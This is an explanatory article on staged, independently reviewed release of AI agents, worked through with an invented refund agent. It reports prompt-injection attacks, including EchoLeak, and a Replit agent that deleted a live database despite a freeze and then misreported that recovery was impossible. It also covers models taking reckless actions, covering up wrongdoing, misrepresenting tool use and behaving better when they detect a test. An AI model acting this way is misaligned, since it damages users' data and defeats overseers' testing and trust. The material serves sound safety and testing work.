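# Independent review and staged release of AI agents: sandboxes, shadow runs and named owners

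## What promoting an AI agent means, and the stages it passes through

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps with tools, such as sending email, changing records or running code. Many organisations now introduce agents in stages. An agent first works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its actions cannot affect anything real. Next, it runs on real work while software blocks its actions. People who did not build it then examine the results, and its actions begin to take effect on a small share of the work. A promotion is a decision to move the agent to a stage with more access, traffic or autonomy. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and partner agencies abroad advise organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. The full guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), lists privileges, behaviour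 and accountability among the risks.

Engineers use "production" to mean the live systems, data and people that an agent's actions really affect. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm when someone believes it, so the reader has a chance to catch it first. An agent's wrong action in production takes effect at once, and nobody can take back a sent email or undo a leak. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of research on agent safety and security, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) compare how chatbots and agents are affected by prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. The attack may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but it can make an agent run unauthorised code, send data out of the company or take an action that nobody can reverse. Their real-world example is EchoLeak, a flaw (since patched) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office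 work. Through this flaw, a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

### An invented example: the refund agent

Suppose an online shop receives 2,000 refund requests a day. The shop and its agent are invented. A team of clerks decides the requests now, which makes the clerks the incumbent: the person, process or earlier agent version that does the work at present. The shop wants to hand the job to an agent that can pay up to $200 on each request. The agent consists of:

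- **Model:** a large language model from an outside developer, fixed to one dated version.
- **Instructions:** the shop's refund policy, with directions for applying it.
- **Tools:** five of them, for looking up an order, checking a delivery record, paying a refund, emailing the customer and handing the case to a clerk.
- **Permissions:** reading order and delivery records, and paying up to $200 per request, only to the card that paid for the order.
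- **Memory settings:** notes on the open case, with nothing carried over from one customer to the next.
- **Safeguards:** a payment service that refuses any refund above $200 and any second refund on the same order, and a log of every tool call.

If the agent paid the maximum on every request, it would pay out $400,000 in a day. Wrongly paying the maximum on only 1% of requests would cost $4,000 a day until someone noticed.

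### What counts as one release candidate

Those six parts, fixed together, make up a release candidate. The term comes from ordinary software. *The Deployment Pipeline* (Farley, 2007) describes a process in which every change a developer commits to the shared code creates a new candidate, and a single identifier ties together the source code, compiled program, configuration and installation scripts. Farley wanted the same compiled program to go through every stage. If a team recompiles it before a performance test, the compiler or a library version may differ, and the team may then test a different program from the one it releases.

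The list of parts is longer for agents, and several of them are not code. According to Qi and colleagues, an agent's risk depends jointly on the model, the prompts, the rules for memory and retrieval, the software around each tool, the runtime safeguards and the arrangements for human oversight. The same model can therefore be acceptable with one set of tools and dangerous with another, and the researchers call for explicit versions of the whole stack.

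For example, if the shop raises the refund agent's limit from $200 to $500, the agent's instructions and model stay the same, but every earlier test was of an agent that could not wrongly refund $400. If the shop lets the agent keep notes between customers, text that one customer wrote can influence another customer's case. If the developer updates the model but keeps the same product name, the shop has a new candidate even though it changed nothing itself, which is the reason for using a fixed, dated version.

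A robotics example shows how such a change can get past the usual checks. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a new version of a robot's grasping skill that succeeds more often but grips 40% harder and skips an optional alignment check. Each grasp stays within the hard limits, so a safeguard that inspects one action at a time finds nothing wrong. But the procedure for undoing a failed grasp relied on the alignment check, so failures are now harder to recover from. Only comparing the two versions before activation would reveal the problem.

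Under a strict reading of the rule, even correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions sends the candidate back to the first stage. This is practical only if the first stage takes little time and effort. Qi and colleagues recommend automatic replay, running the candidate on recorded past inputs, after every change to the model, the memory policy or the software around the tools. The recordings should include earlier incidents and known attacks.

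### Where the stages come from

Software teams worked this way long before AI agents. A common arrangement has four environments: development, where programmers write the code; testing, where they check it on a system that resembles the real one; acceptance, where the customer tries it; and production. Teams often moved a program from one environment to the next by hand. Farley complained that someone always forgot a configuration file, and proposed automating the process as a series of gates. A gate is the set of conditions a candidate must meet, and approvals it must receive, before it is promoted. The decisive one in Farley's pipeline was the acceptance gate, because the deployment system would not install a candidate that had failed any acceptance test.

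Security specialists had another reason to keep the environments apart. A US federal control, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-4(1) Separate Test Environments*, requires staff to analyse changes in a separate environment before they reach the operational one, looking for flaws, weaknesses, incompatibility "or intentional malice". The separation must also keep tests from disturbing the live system and live information from leaking into the test system.

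Separation of duties, a much older idea from accounting, also guards against malice. The standard example is a cheque that needs two signatures. Similarly, firms avoid letting the employee who receives payments also write off debts. NIST, the US standards institute, adopted the principle for computer systems. Its *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* lists reducing "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion" among the purposes of separating duties. A person acting alone cannot both do the damage and hide it, although two people who conspire still can. In one of the document's examples, staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audits.

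The practices inherited from software work less well for agents. An acceptance test checks that a program does a specified thing, and a conventional program follows paths its programmers wrote, but an agent chooses its own path. With five tools and ten steps, the refund agent has 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible sequences of tool calls, before counting what it might write in each email. Qi and colleagues call exhaustive testing of long tasks intractable for this reason. A test suite still catches known faults, but the later stages, where the agent handles real work under restrictions, matter more than they did in 2007.

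### The path, stage by stage

In the sandbox, the refund agent has all five of its tools, connected to copies of the real systems. The orders belong to made-up customers and the payment service moves no money. The shop wants to learn whether the agent can do the job at all, and what it does when a tool fails or a customer's message contains a planted instruction. The shop can also replay last month's requests here, with the names removed. This stage produces a log of every tool call and a collection of failures, and the builders turn the failures into tests for the next candidate.

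The next stage is the shadow run. The agent receives live requests and reads live order records, but the payment and email tools only record what it would have done. The clerks still decide every case. The record pairs each of the agent's proposals with what the clerk did, so the shop can see how good the agent's judgement is on real requests, including unusual ones that nobody had thought to invent. No money is at stake, but this is still a real promotion because the agent and its logs now hold customers' personal data.

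An independent reviewer then examines the candidate. This person did not build it, does not depend on its release, and can reject it. The reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports the promotion the builders requested, and may rerun tests or design new ones. The agent gains no access during the review. The review ends with a written decision that states any conditions and applies only to that candidate.

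If the answer is yes, the agent starts acting for real on a small scale. This is a limited live release, which engineers call a canary release. The shop might begin with 100 requests a day and a ceiling of $50 per request, which caps the daily loss at $5,000 instead of $400,000. It can then see the consequences of the agent's decisions for the first time, such as customers who complain, customers who make a second claim, and payments that fail. Payment records and complaints add to the evidence from the logs. Further promotions raise the agent's share of requests and the ceiling. A rollback returns the agent to its previous version or a lower level of access, which here could mean giving the requests back to the clerks. Throughout, one identified person, the named owner, is responsible for the agent's behaviour and has the authority to stop it.

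An agent should have to meet numerical thresholds to move from one stage to the next. Qi and colleagues suggest first setting hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, along with a minimum standard for the completeness of the logs, and only then improving success rate, speed and cost within those limits. As a rule of thumb, they write, many teams in safety-critical work accept catastrophic events in fewer than 0.1% of high-risk test cases. If the shop handles 2,000 requests a day, 0.1% would mean two catastrophic events a day. This conversion is rough because high-risk test cases are harder than a normal day's requests, but the shop should do it before adopting anyone else's threshold.

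A gate also applies only to a particular setting. In Qin and colleagues' robot pipeline, the same candidate may qualify for full use in simulation and conditional use on a real robot, but not for any use in a space shared with people.

### Three published versions of the path

There is no standard sequence of stages. The survey by Qi and colleagues recommends six, but its detailed description has seven because it treats red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the agent, as a separate stage. Qin and colleagues use seven stages for upgrading a robot's skills. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, guidance for workflows that act on code repositories, has four.

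| | Qi and colleagues | Qin and colleagues | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before live inputs | Replay of known failures; simulation; sandbox and red teaming | Registration; compatibility checks; sandbox | None listed |
| Live inputs, no effect on production | Read-only shadow mode | Shadow deployment beside the active version | Report-only mode; staged preview; shadow evaluation on a non-production target |
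| Real effects | Canary release | Gated activation | Direct production writes |
| Afterwards | Continuous monitoring | Monitoring; rollback and audit | None listed |

The two research pipelines and GitHub's ladder order the stages differently. In both pipelines, the agent acts in isolation before it meets live inputs. On GitHub's ladder, people first review what the workflow reports and proposes, and later let it write to a safe copy if the way it writes data needs testing. GitHub's order lets a team reject a workflow with poor judgement before building a realistic copy for it. That order would be wrong for the refund agent, because the agent might obey instructions planted in a customer's message, and the shop should find that out before letting it read other customers' records.

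The word "shadow" is more confusing because the three sources use it for different tests. Qi and colleagues use it for running on real inputs with every side effect blocked. Qin and colleagues add a comparison in which the candidate and the active version receive the same inputs, only the active version has control, and the system measures how far their outputs diverge. The candidate runs in a parallel simulator because two controllers cannot drive one robot arm at once. GitHub's shadow evaluation makes real writes to a non-production target, while its "staged" mode previews proposed writes. By the usual definition of a shadow run (live inputs, proposed actions recorded, no effects), GitHub's staged mode is the shadow run, and its shadow evaluation is closer to a sandbox test fed with live events.

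A team that uses the word without its definition can miss a class of faults. Suppose a customer sends two messages about one broken lamp, a minute apart. A read-only run records two proposals to pay. To learn whether the payment service would refuse the second, the shop has to send both to a working copy of that service. GitHub gives duplicates like these as one of the reasons for its extra stage.

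The survey's table of release gates also blurs the distinction between shadow runs and limited live releases by putting "shadow mode or limited traffic live deployment" in a single tier with one set of thresholds. Two separate gates would be safer, because the refund agent's mistakes cost money only in the live release.

Of the three, only Qin and colleagues test their sequence in an experiment, using a simulated robot arm and upgrades in which they planted faults. Over six rounds of upgrades and 15 repeated runs, putting each new version straight into use led to an unsafe-activation rate of 60% in the last round, compared with zero for the staged pipeline. Task success was 72.9% without the stages and 67.4% with them, a difference that 15 runs cannot distinguish from chance. In a separate test, 40% of the regressions that the pipeline detected before activation surfaced only in the shadow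 stage. The sandbox missed every case of one fault, unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. Using both stages seems justified, but an organization could find a very different share from the 40%, because that figure reflects the researchers' own mix of faults and even the "live" inputs were simulated.

None of the three lists includes a stage for review by people who did not build the candidate. The robot pipeline comes closest, because one form of activation in it waits for human approval. All three lists come from the software side of the history, where a candidate moves through a series of environments with automated gates. An organisation that also wants separation of duties has to add it.

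## Sandbox testing: what it can show and what it misses

A sandbox must contain the agent and show testers how it would behave in production. These purposes partly conflict, because most restrictions that make a sandbox safer also make it less realistic.

### Building the sandbox

Engineers isolate an agent in several layers, so that a mistake in one layer does not expose the live systems. For the refund agent, the shop's engineers would start by running it in a container or virtual machine that shares no files or running programs with the shop's own servers. If the agent deletes files or runs harmful code, the damage stays on a machine that the engineers can discard.

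Network limits control what that machine can contact. The safest default is to block everything except the few services the test needs, such as the language model and the simulated tools. Then, if the agent obeys an instruction planted in a customer's message, it cannot send order records to an outside address.

The engineers also issue test credentials, passwords or keys that only the test services accept. If the network limits fail and the agent reaches the live payment service, that service will reject its key. This protection fails if someone leaves a live key in a file the agent can read. In their survey, Qi and colleagues list restricted credentials among an agent's basic components, along with "least privilege", which means giving each tool only the permissions its job requires.

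Copying real orders into the sandbox gives the agent realistic cases, including duplicates and half-completed records, but it puts customers' personal data into a test system and its logs. Synthetic records avoid this, but they contain only the oddities the testers thought to include. Removing names from the copied orders helps, although customers often put names and addresses in the text of their complaints.

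Simulated tools stand in for services that would have real effects. For example, a simulated payment service has the same commands and error messages as the live one, but it only writes "refund $40" in a test database. Small differences between the two can limit what the test shows. If the simulation accepts a second refund on the same order and the live service refuses it, the test cannot show how the agent reacts to a refusal.

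A log records every message, tool call and result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls this record a trajectory and argues that many failures are visible only there. For example, the refund agent might look up the wrong order and still pay the right amount because both orders cost $40. The engineers should store the log where the agent cannot edit it.

Finally, software resets everything to the same starting state before each run. Otherwise, a refund from Monday's run could make Tuesday's run fail because the order already has a refund, and the testers would blame the agent. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) describe Thinkingbox, a sandbox for business agents that opens a new isolated session for every attempt. They warn that scores from repeated attempts become unreliable if the attempts share database rows or stored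 results.

Test environments have failed to contain agents, as Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. Engineers therefore need to test the sandbox's isolation as well as the agent.

### The Replit case

The company Replit makes an AI agent that builds software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 the agent deleted a live database during a trial by Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The app was only a demonstration, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, but the data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

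The project was under a freeze on all changes. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had also told the agent repeatedly to change nothing, including eleven times in capital letters. But these warnings were only text in the agent's input, and its database connection still accepted commands to delete data. Lemkin had not realised that the preview and live versions of the app used the same database.

When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent said a rollback would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Testers should therefore check the database itself and never rely on an agent's account of what it did.

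Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but cannot act. According to a company statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, developers could previously separate the databases only by setting this up themselves. The company also said in the statement that the agent "cannot modify production data under any circumstance".

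According to Replit's documentation, *Development and production databases*, the agent can now change the development database but can read production data only through a replica, a copy that accepts no changes. Users can also test an update on a temporary copy of production before publishing it. Replit shut down the shared databases of its older system on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after the deletion.

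The agent's work can still reach the production database indirectly. If the agent deletes a column in development, publishing the app deletes it in production too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning. This is far better than the arrangement in 2025, when the agent could run commands directly on live data with no safeguard.

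### What to test

Once the isolation works, the testers need a set of tests, and past failures are the easiest place to start. In its guidance on continuous testing, Anthropic advises the team responsible for each production incident to write a test for it and keep that test permanently. The whole set runs on a schedule and after each change to the agent. If the refund agent once refunded a parcel still in transit, the test presents the same order and message and passes only if the agent makes no payment.

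Ordinary tasks show whether the agent can do the job. The refund agent should receive typical requests in roughly their usual proportions, including many that it ought to refuse. Marking the results is harder than for conventional software because, as Huo and colleagues point out, several responses may be equally acceptable. For example, the agent can word a polite email in different ways, or check the delivery record before or after the order. A practical solution is to check the database afterwards to confirm that the right order has a refund of the right amount and that nothing else has changed.

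Testers use hostile inputs to see what happens when someone tries to take control of the agent. They might hide "refund every order on this account" in a complaint, or in a note the agent reads when it looks up the order. They then examine the agent's payments, emails and attempts to contact outside addresses. Passing a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attacker who studies it and invents a new one.

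Testers can easily create tool outages in a sandbox, which is hard to do safely anywhere else. They can make the delivery lookup time out, or let the payment service record a refund and then lose its confirmation. An agent that tries again may pay twice, and one that assumes success may promise a customer money that never arrives. Teams seem to neglect these tests. Huo and colleagues cite evidence from open-source agent projects that only 7–8% of tests cover security, performance, resilience and similar requirements, and most of those concern security.

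### Repeated trials and pass^k

An agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next with nothing changed, because a language model produces text by randomly choosing each piece from a range of likely ones. A different choice early in a task can lead to different tool calls and a different outcome, so a single run is a sample of the agent's behaviour.

Two similarly named measures summarise repeated runs. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a study of agent testing, defines pass@k as the share of tasks on which the agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k as the share on which it succeeds every time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k in *τ-bench*. The model GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of their tasks, and succeeded eight times in a row on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks.

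Suppose the refund agent has a 90% chance of handling any request correctly, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts is:

0.9⁸ = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.43

So pass^8 is about 43%, while pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or practically 100%. The higher figure is relevant when someone can compare eight attempts and keep the best, as a programmer might with eight drafts of a function. It doesn't apply to refunds, because the agent pays out the money on its first attempt. To have a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, the agent would need to succeed on about 98.7% of attempts.

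The calculation assumes that all requests are equally difficult for the agent. Another agent might always succeed on 90% of requests and always fail on the other 10%. Its average would also be 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90% instead of 43%. This agent would be much easier to use safely, as long as the shop could recognise the difficult requests and send them to the clerks.

### Current scores on business tasks

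Li and colleagues used Thinkingbox to run a benchmark of this kind in 2026. It has 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, support at an online bank, and staff support at a consulting firm. Each task starts with a set of synthetic records, a written policy and a simulated user with a goal. The user opens with an incomplete request and gives more facts only if the agent asks. When the conversation ends, software inspects the records. The attempt passes only if every check passes, so an agent that refunds the correct order but alters another customer's record fails.

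The researchers gave each model 20 attempts at every task, which makes 10,140 attempts per model. Four of the results were:

| Model | Average success per attempt | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average, so a test with one attempt per task would give them similar scores. But GPT-6 Astra completed nearly half the tasks on every attempt, compared with fewer than a fifth for Kimi-K3. GPT-6 Astra's failures were concentrated in particular tasks, while Kimi-K3's were spread more widely. Qwen3.8-27B is an even clearer case of inconsistency, as it solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts.

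Retail was the easiest area on average and is the closest to the refund agent's work. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 80.7% of retail attempts and Kimi-K3 on 82.2%, so even these models failed nearly one time in five. A shop with 2,000 requests a day could not accept that failure rate without some other check on the agent's decisions.

In about 80% of failures, averaged across the models, the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes continued as if the action had worked. In another 10%, the agent made a wrong change, such as updating the wrong record, and sometimes reported success. The researchers sorted failures by visible signs in the logs, so the categories do not establish causes. They do suggest that outage tests deserve more than the small share of effort teams now give them.

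Other recent studies find similar inconsistency. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores were two to three times higher when agents had to succeed at least once in three attempts than when they had to succeed all three times. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran each task five times. Of the 24 tasks that agents passed at least once, they passed only 12 every time. The average score hardly changed between runs, because gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others. A team that reruns its tests and compares only the averages could miss this inconsistency.

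### Unrealistic conditions and rare failures

Even a careful sandbox is much simpler than a real business. The retail records in Li and colleagues' benchmark have 86 rows, and the largest of the five collections has 231. A real shop has far more orders, as well as customers with identical names and records that an old system copied incorrectly. The simulated users cooperate and keep the same goal throughout, whereas real customers change their minds and sometimes lie. The researchers also removed tasks with ambiguous goals because software could not mark them fairly, but real customers will still send ambiguous requests.

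These simplifications mostly make the job easier, so sandbox scores probably overstate performance. But they can also understate it. If a simulated user invents an order number, the agent may fail because of a fault in the test.

Long tasks are especially hard to imitate. Anthropic found that early versions of Claude Mythos Preview occasionally took reckless actions on difficult tasks, such as shutting down colleagues' jobs along with the one a researcher had asked them to stop. The company did not know how serious the risk was when it first let staff use the model. Its automated tests could not easily reproduce the long sessions on networked computers in which the problem appeared.

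Rare failures would be hard to find even in a perfectly realistic sandbox. If the refund agent makes a particular serious mistake once in 10,000 requests, the shop will see it about every five days. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing it, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. The testers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. In general, a test with no failures in n runs can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/n.

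Some behaviour is far rarer than that. Anthropic's monitoring found clear attempts by early versions of the model to cover up wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code. Testers would need to run about three million ordinary tasks to find something that rare. They can instead create situations that make a failure more likely, such as an outage halfway through a payment. This is a good way to discover a fault, but testers can learn little from the failure rate about how often the fault will occur in production. Huo and colleagues note that the field has no accepted standard for how much testing is enough.

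### Evaluation awareness

More test runs do not stop a model from recognising that it may be under test. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, can change how the model behaves. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. The company did not trust the results to represent the model's behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

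A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used a tool that translates Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity into short text descriptions, and searched them for phrases such as "safety evaluation". The company reported in April 2026 that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite.

The percentage depends heavily on whether one counts turns or whole investigations. Of the individual conversation turns, 7.6% showed awareness, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. A majority of investigations, which can contain several conversations, showed some awareness, partly because some ended with an open discussion of the test. For comparison, Anthropic examined about 2,700 turns from its staff's real work with Claude Code and found signs of awareness in only seven, or 0.3%. The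 real work was mostly less dramatic than the tests, and Anthropic cautions that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour, Anthropic's researchers weakened that awareness in an early version of the model. They compared the model's internal activity on prompts that described a test with its activity on similar prompts that did not, then suppressed the difference during the behavioural tests. Misbehaviour increased moderately, mainly in helping users with harmful requests. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without any suppression. Awareness therefore seems to have made this model's test results somewhat too favourable, but not worthless.

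The newest figures are higher, but come from a different method. cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An AI investigator examined each transcript with tools for reading the model's internal activity, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that evaluation awareness was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

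The rise from 32% to 43% is more informative than the change from 29% to 43%, because all four models went through the same procedure. The 29% figure also includes cases where awareness made no difference to the model's actions, so the change from 29% to 43% shouldn't be read as a measured increase. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether awareness made the newest model behave better or worse, or by how much.

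In a small outside experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong author peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. According to Anthropic's announcement (2026), Fable 5.2 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough that testers should take seriously the possibility that a model behaves differently when told it is being tested.

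Evaluation awareness weakens good results much more than bad ones. If the refund agent steals or leaks data in a sandbox, the shop has good reason to reject it, whether or not the model recognised the test. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because the agent may behave differently with real customers. The testers can remove obvious clues, such as a customer called Test User or a payment tool with "mock" in its name, but they cannot be sure which other clues the model is using. They can also compare how the agent behaves in the sandbox and on live requests.

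## Shadow runs and replay: testing on real work without letting the agent act

A shadow run uses live requests, so nobody has to guess which requests are typical, and the inputs contain fewer clues that a test is under way. Replay doesn't use live requests, but it lets a team test every new version of the agent on the same work.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer tells the shop that a $40 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The request goes to a clerk as usual, and software sends a copy to the agent. The copy should contain everything the clerk can see at that moment, including earlier messages and photos. If the agent gets its copy an hour late, the clerk may already have paid, and the agent will correctly refuse a second refund. The shop would then record a disagreement caused only by the delay.

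The agent plans its work and looks up the order and the delivery record. Both lookups only read data, so the software between the agent and its tools passes them to the live systems. The agent learns that the lamp cost $40 and arrived yesterday.

The agent then calls the payment tool, which is a write operation. The software records the order number, the amount and the time, blocks the payment, and returns a simulated confirmation. The agent then writes an email to the customer as if the payment had gone through, and the software records and blocks that too. As a second barrier, the agent's credentials should not permit writes, because a bug in the blocking software could otherwise let a real payment through.

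Meanwhile the clerk decides the case without seeing the agent's proposal. A clerk who saw it might copy it, and the agreement rate would rise even though the agent had not improved. When the clerk closes the case, the software pairs the two decisions. GitHub advises teams to save each prediction when the agent makes it rather than reconstruct it from logs later. It also recommends recording who or what made each later correction. A supervisor who reverses a clerk's refund provides good evidence about the right answer, but a script that closes old cases every night provides none.

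### Replay, previews and shadow evaluation

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes more than one way to replay old work. A "narrate" replay steps through the stored record without running anything. A "live" replay repeats the original plan on the live systems, so replaying the refund agent this way would pay customers twice. The useful mode for testing a new version is "mock" replay, in which the new model does its own reasoning but receives the tool results recorded the first time. The team can then compare the two versions' observations, inferences and decisions.

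Mock replay has no recorded result to return when the new agent makes a tool call the old one never made, such as checking the delivery record. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, worked on this problem at OpenAI with about 120,000 recorded sessions in which employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. They used a second language model to generate the missing tool results. To test realism, they asked another model to tell a session's real continuation from a simulated one. With the basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time.

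The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. With these, the judge picked the simulated version 49.5% of the time, about as often as by guessing. But the judge and the simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still spot differences.

In a larger study, the same team replayed ChatGPT conversations, drawing on about 1.3 million. They cut each sampled conversation off after a user's message, had a candidate model write the next reply, and measured how often it misbehaved in each of 20 ways. They used these rates as forecasts and compared them with the real rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were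 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

The forecasts were most useful when behaviour changed a lot between models. On the categories both methods covered, when a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2.

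Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the live one. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A team building a replay system should therefore put much of its effort into making the tools behave realistically, especially if the agent uses them at every step.

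Real inputs also seem to solve much of the evaluation-awareness problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 98.9–100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. These were chats, however, and an agent in a shadow run may find other clues that it is being tested, such as a payment that never appears in the order record.

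GitHub's staged mode is enough when the main risk is a bad decision, because maintainers can judge the proposed writes by reading them. Teams need GitHub's shadow evaluation when a write itself could fail, for example because a permission blocks an update in another repository. In a shadow evaluation, maintainers inspect what the agent actually produced.

In GitHub's example, one repository holds the live events and people's final decisions, a second stores predictions and corrections, and a temporary third receives the test writes. The guidance warns against letting the test copy become a new source of truth. The shop would have this problem if clerks started looking up refunds in the agent's test database.

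| Method | Inputs | Writes | What the team can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Live | Recorded and blocked | Whether the agent decides well on current work |
| Mock replay | Recorded | Answered from the recording | How a new version differs from the old one on the same work |
| GitHub's staged mode | Live | Previewed for maintainers | Whether the proposed changes are reasonable |
| GitHub's shadow evaluation | Live | Carried out on a safe target | Whether the writes work correctly |

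### Scoring the results

The most important thing to score is whether the agent proposed the right refund on the right order. Superficial signs of success or failure can mislead the person or model marking the conversation. *CARE* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, examines two real refund conversations from Saudi Arabia. In one, the customer was frustrated, and the agent never gave a refund status and displayed an order from the wrong merchant, but close inspection showed that the agent had acted correctly. In the other, the customer named one merchant and the agent looked up an order from another. The customer confirmed that order, and the conversation ended with a transfer to a person. It could look like a normal handover, but the agent had never checked the order the customer meant.

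Testers should also score which tools the agent used and in what order. If the refund agent pays before checking the delivery record, a correct refund may have been luck. Testers should score the order only for steps where it matters.

Forbidden actions need a separate count that good results elsewhere can't offset. An attempt to refund $250 is a failure even if the payment service would have refused it. When the rules change, a team can run old proposals through the new rules and list the differences. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) calls this list a "decision diff". It shows the actions that the change would newly allow, send to a person or deny. If the shop wanted to raise the agent's limit to $500, the list would show which of last month's refunds the agent could now have paid by itself.

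Cost and delay are easier to measure. *Shadow Mode for Agentic AI* (2026), an engineer's blog post, recommends scoring both alongside success and compliance with policy, and recording every step. The delay measured in a shadow run is probably shorter than it would be in real use, because a simulated confirmation comes back at once and a real payment takes time.

Qin and colleagues combine such comparisons in a measure of divergence. For each input t, their shadow stage computes

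Δ(t) = d(y_old(t), y_new(t)),

where y_old is the active version's output, y_new is the candidate's output, and d measures the distance between them. For refunds, d could be the difference in dollars. If the clerk pays $40 and the agent pays nothing, the divergence is 40. If the shop only cares whether the decisions match, d could be 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

The robot system records differences in outputs, in warnings from its safety rules, and in how the task ran. Two versions of the refund agent might both pay $40 even though one called the payment tool five times. To compare versions over many tasks, the researchers also compute a "behavioural signature" for each: its rates or averages for success, time, retries, rule violations, anomalies and recovery. They treat an upgrade as suspicious if success improves while the safety-related numbers get much worse. In their example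 of the robot that grips harder, the anomaly rate rose from 0.05 to 0.18. Combining all six numbers into one score could hide such a change behind the better success rate.

### Disagreement with the incumbent

The size of the difference between the agent's decision and the clerk's doesn't show which of them is wrong. If the clerk misreads the policy and the agent applies it correctly, the difference is as large as if the agent had made the mistake. So someone has to review the disagreements, preferably without knowing which decision came from the agent.

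Suppose on one day the agent and the clerks disagree on 120 of the 2,000 requests, or 6%. Reviewers find that only the clerk was wrong in 50 cases, only the agent was wrong in 30, and both decisions were acceptable in the other 40. The agent therefore made 20 fewer mistakes than the clerks, although a manager who saw only the 6% might have rejected it. The agent could still be the worse choice if its mistakes were more expensive. If each of its 30 errors cost $200 and each of the clerks' 50 cost $20, the agent's would total $6,000 and the clerks' $1,000.

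The agent and the clerk can also make the same mistake. To find out how often this happens, the reviewers need to check a random sample of the 1,880 requests on which the agent and clerk agreed. If 2 out of 200 are wrong, the best estimate is 1%, or about 19 more errors by the agent that day. Because the sample is small, the true number could be between about 2 and 67. These shared errors add equally to the agent's and the clerks' error counts, so they do not affect the comparison between them, but they do affect whether the agent is good enough.

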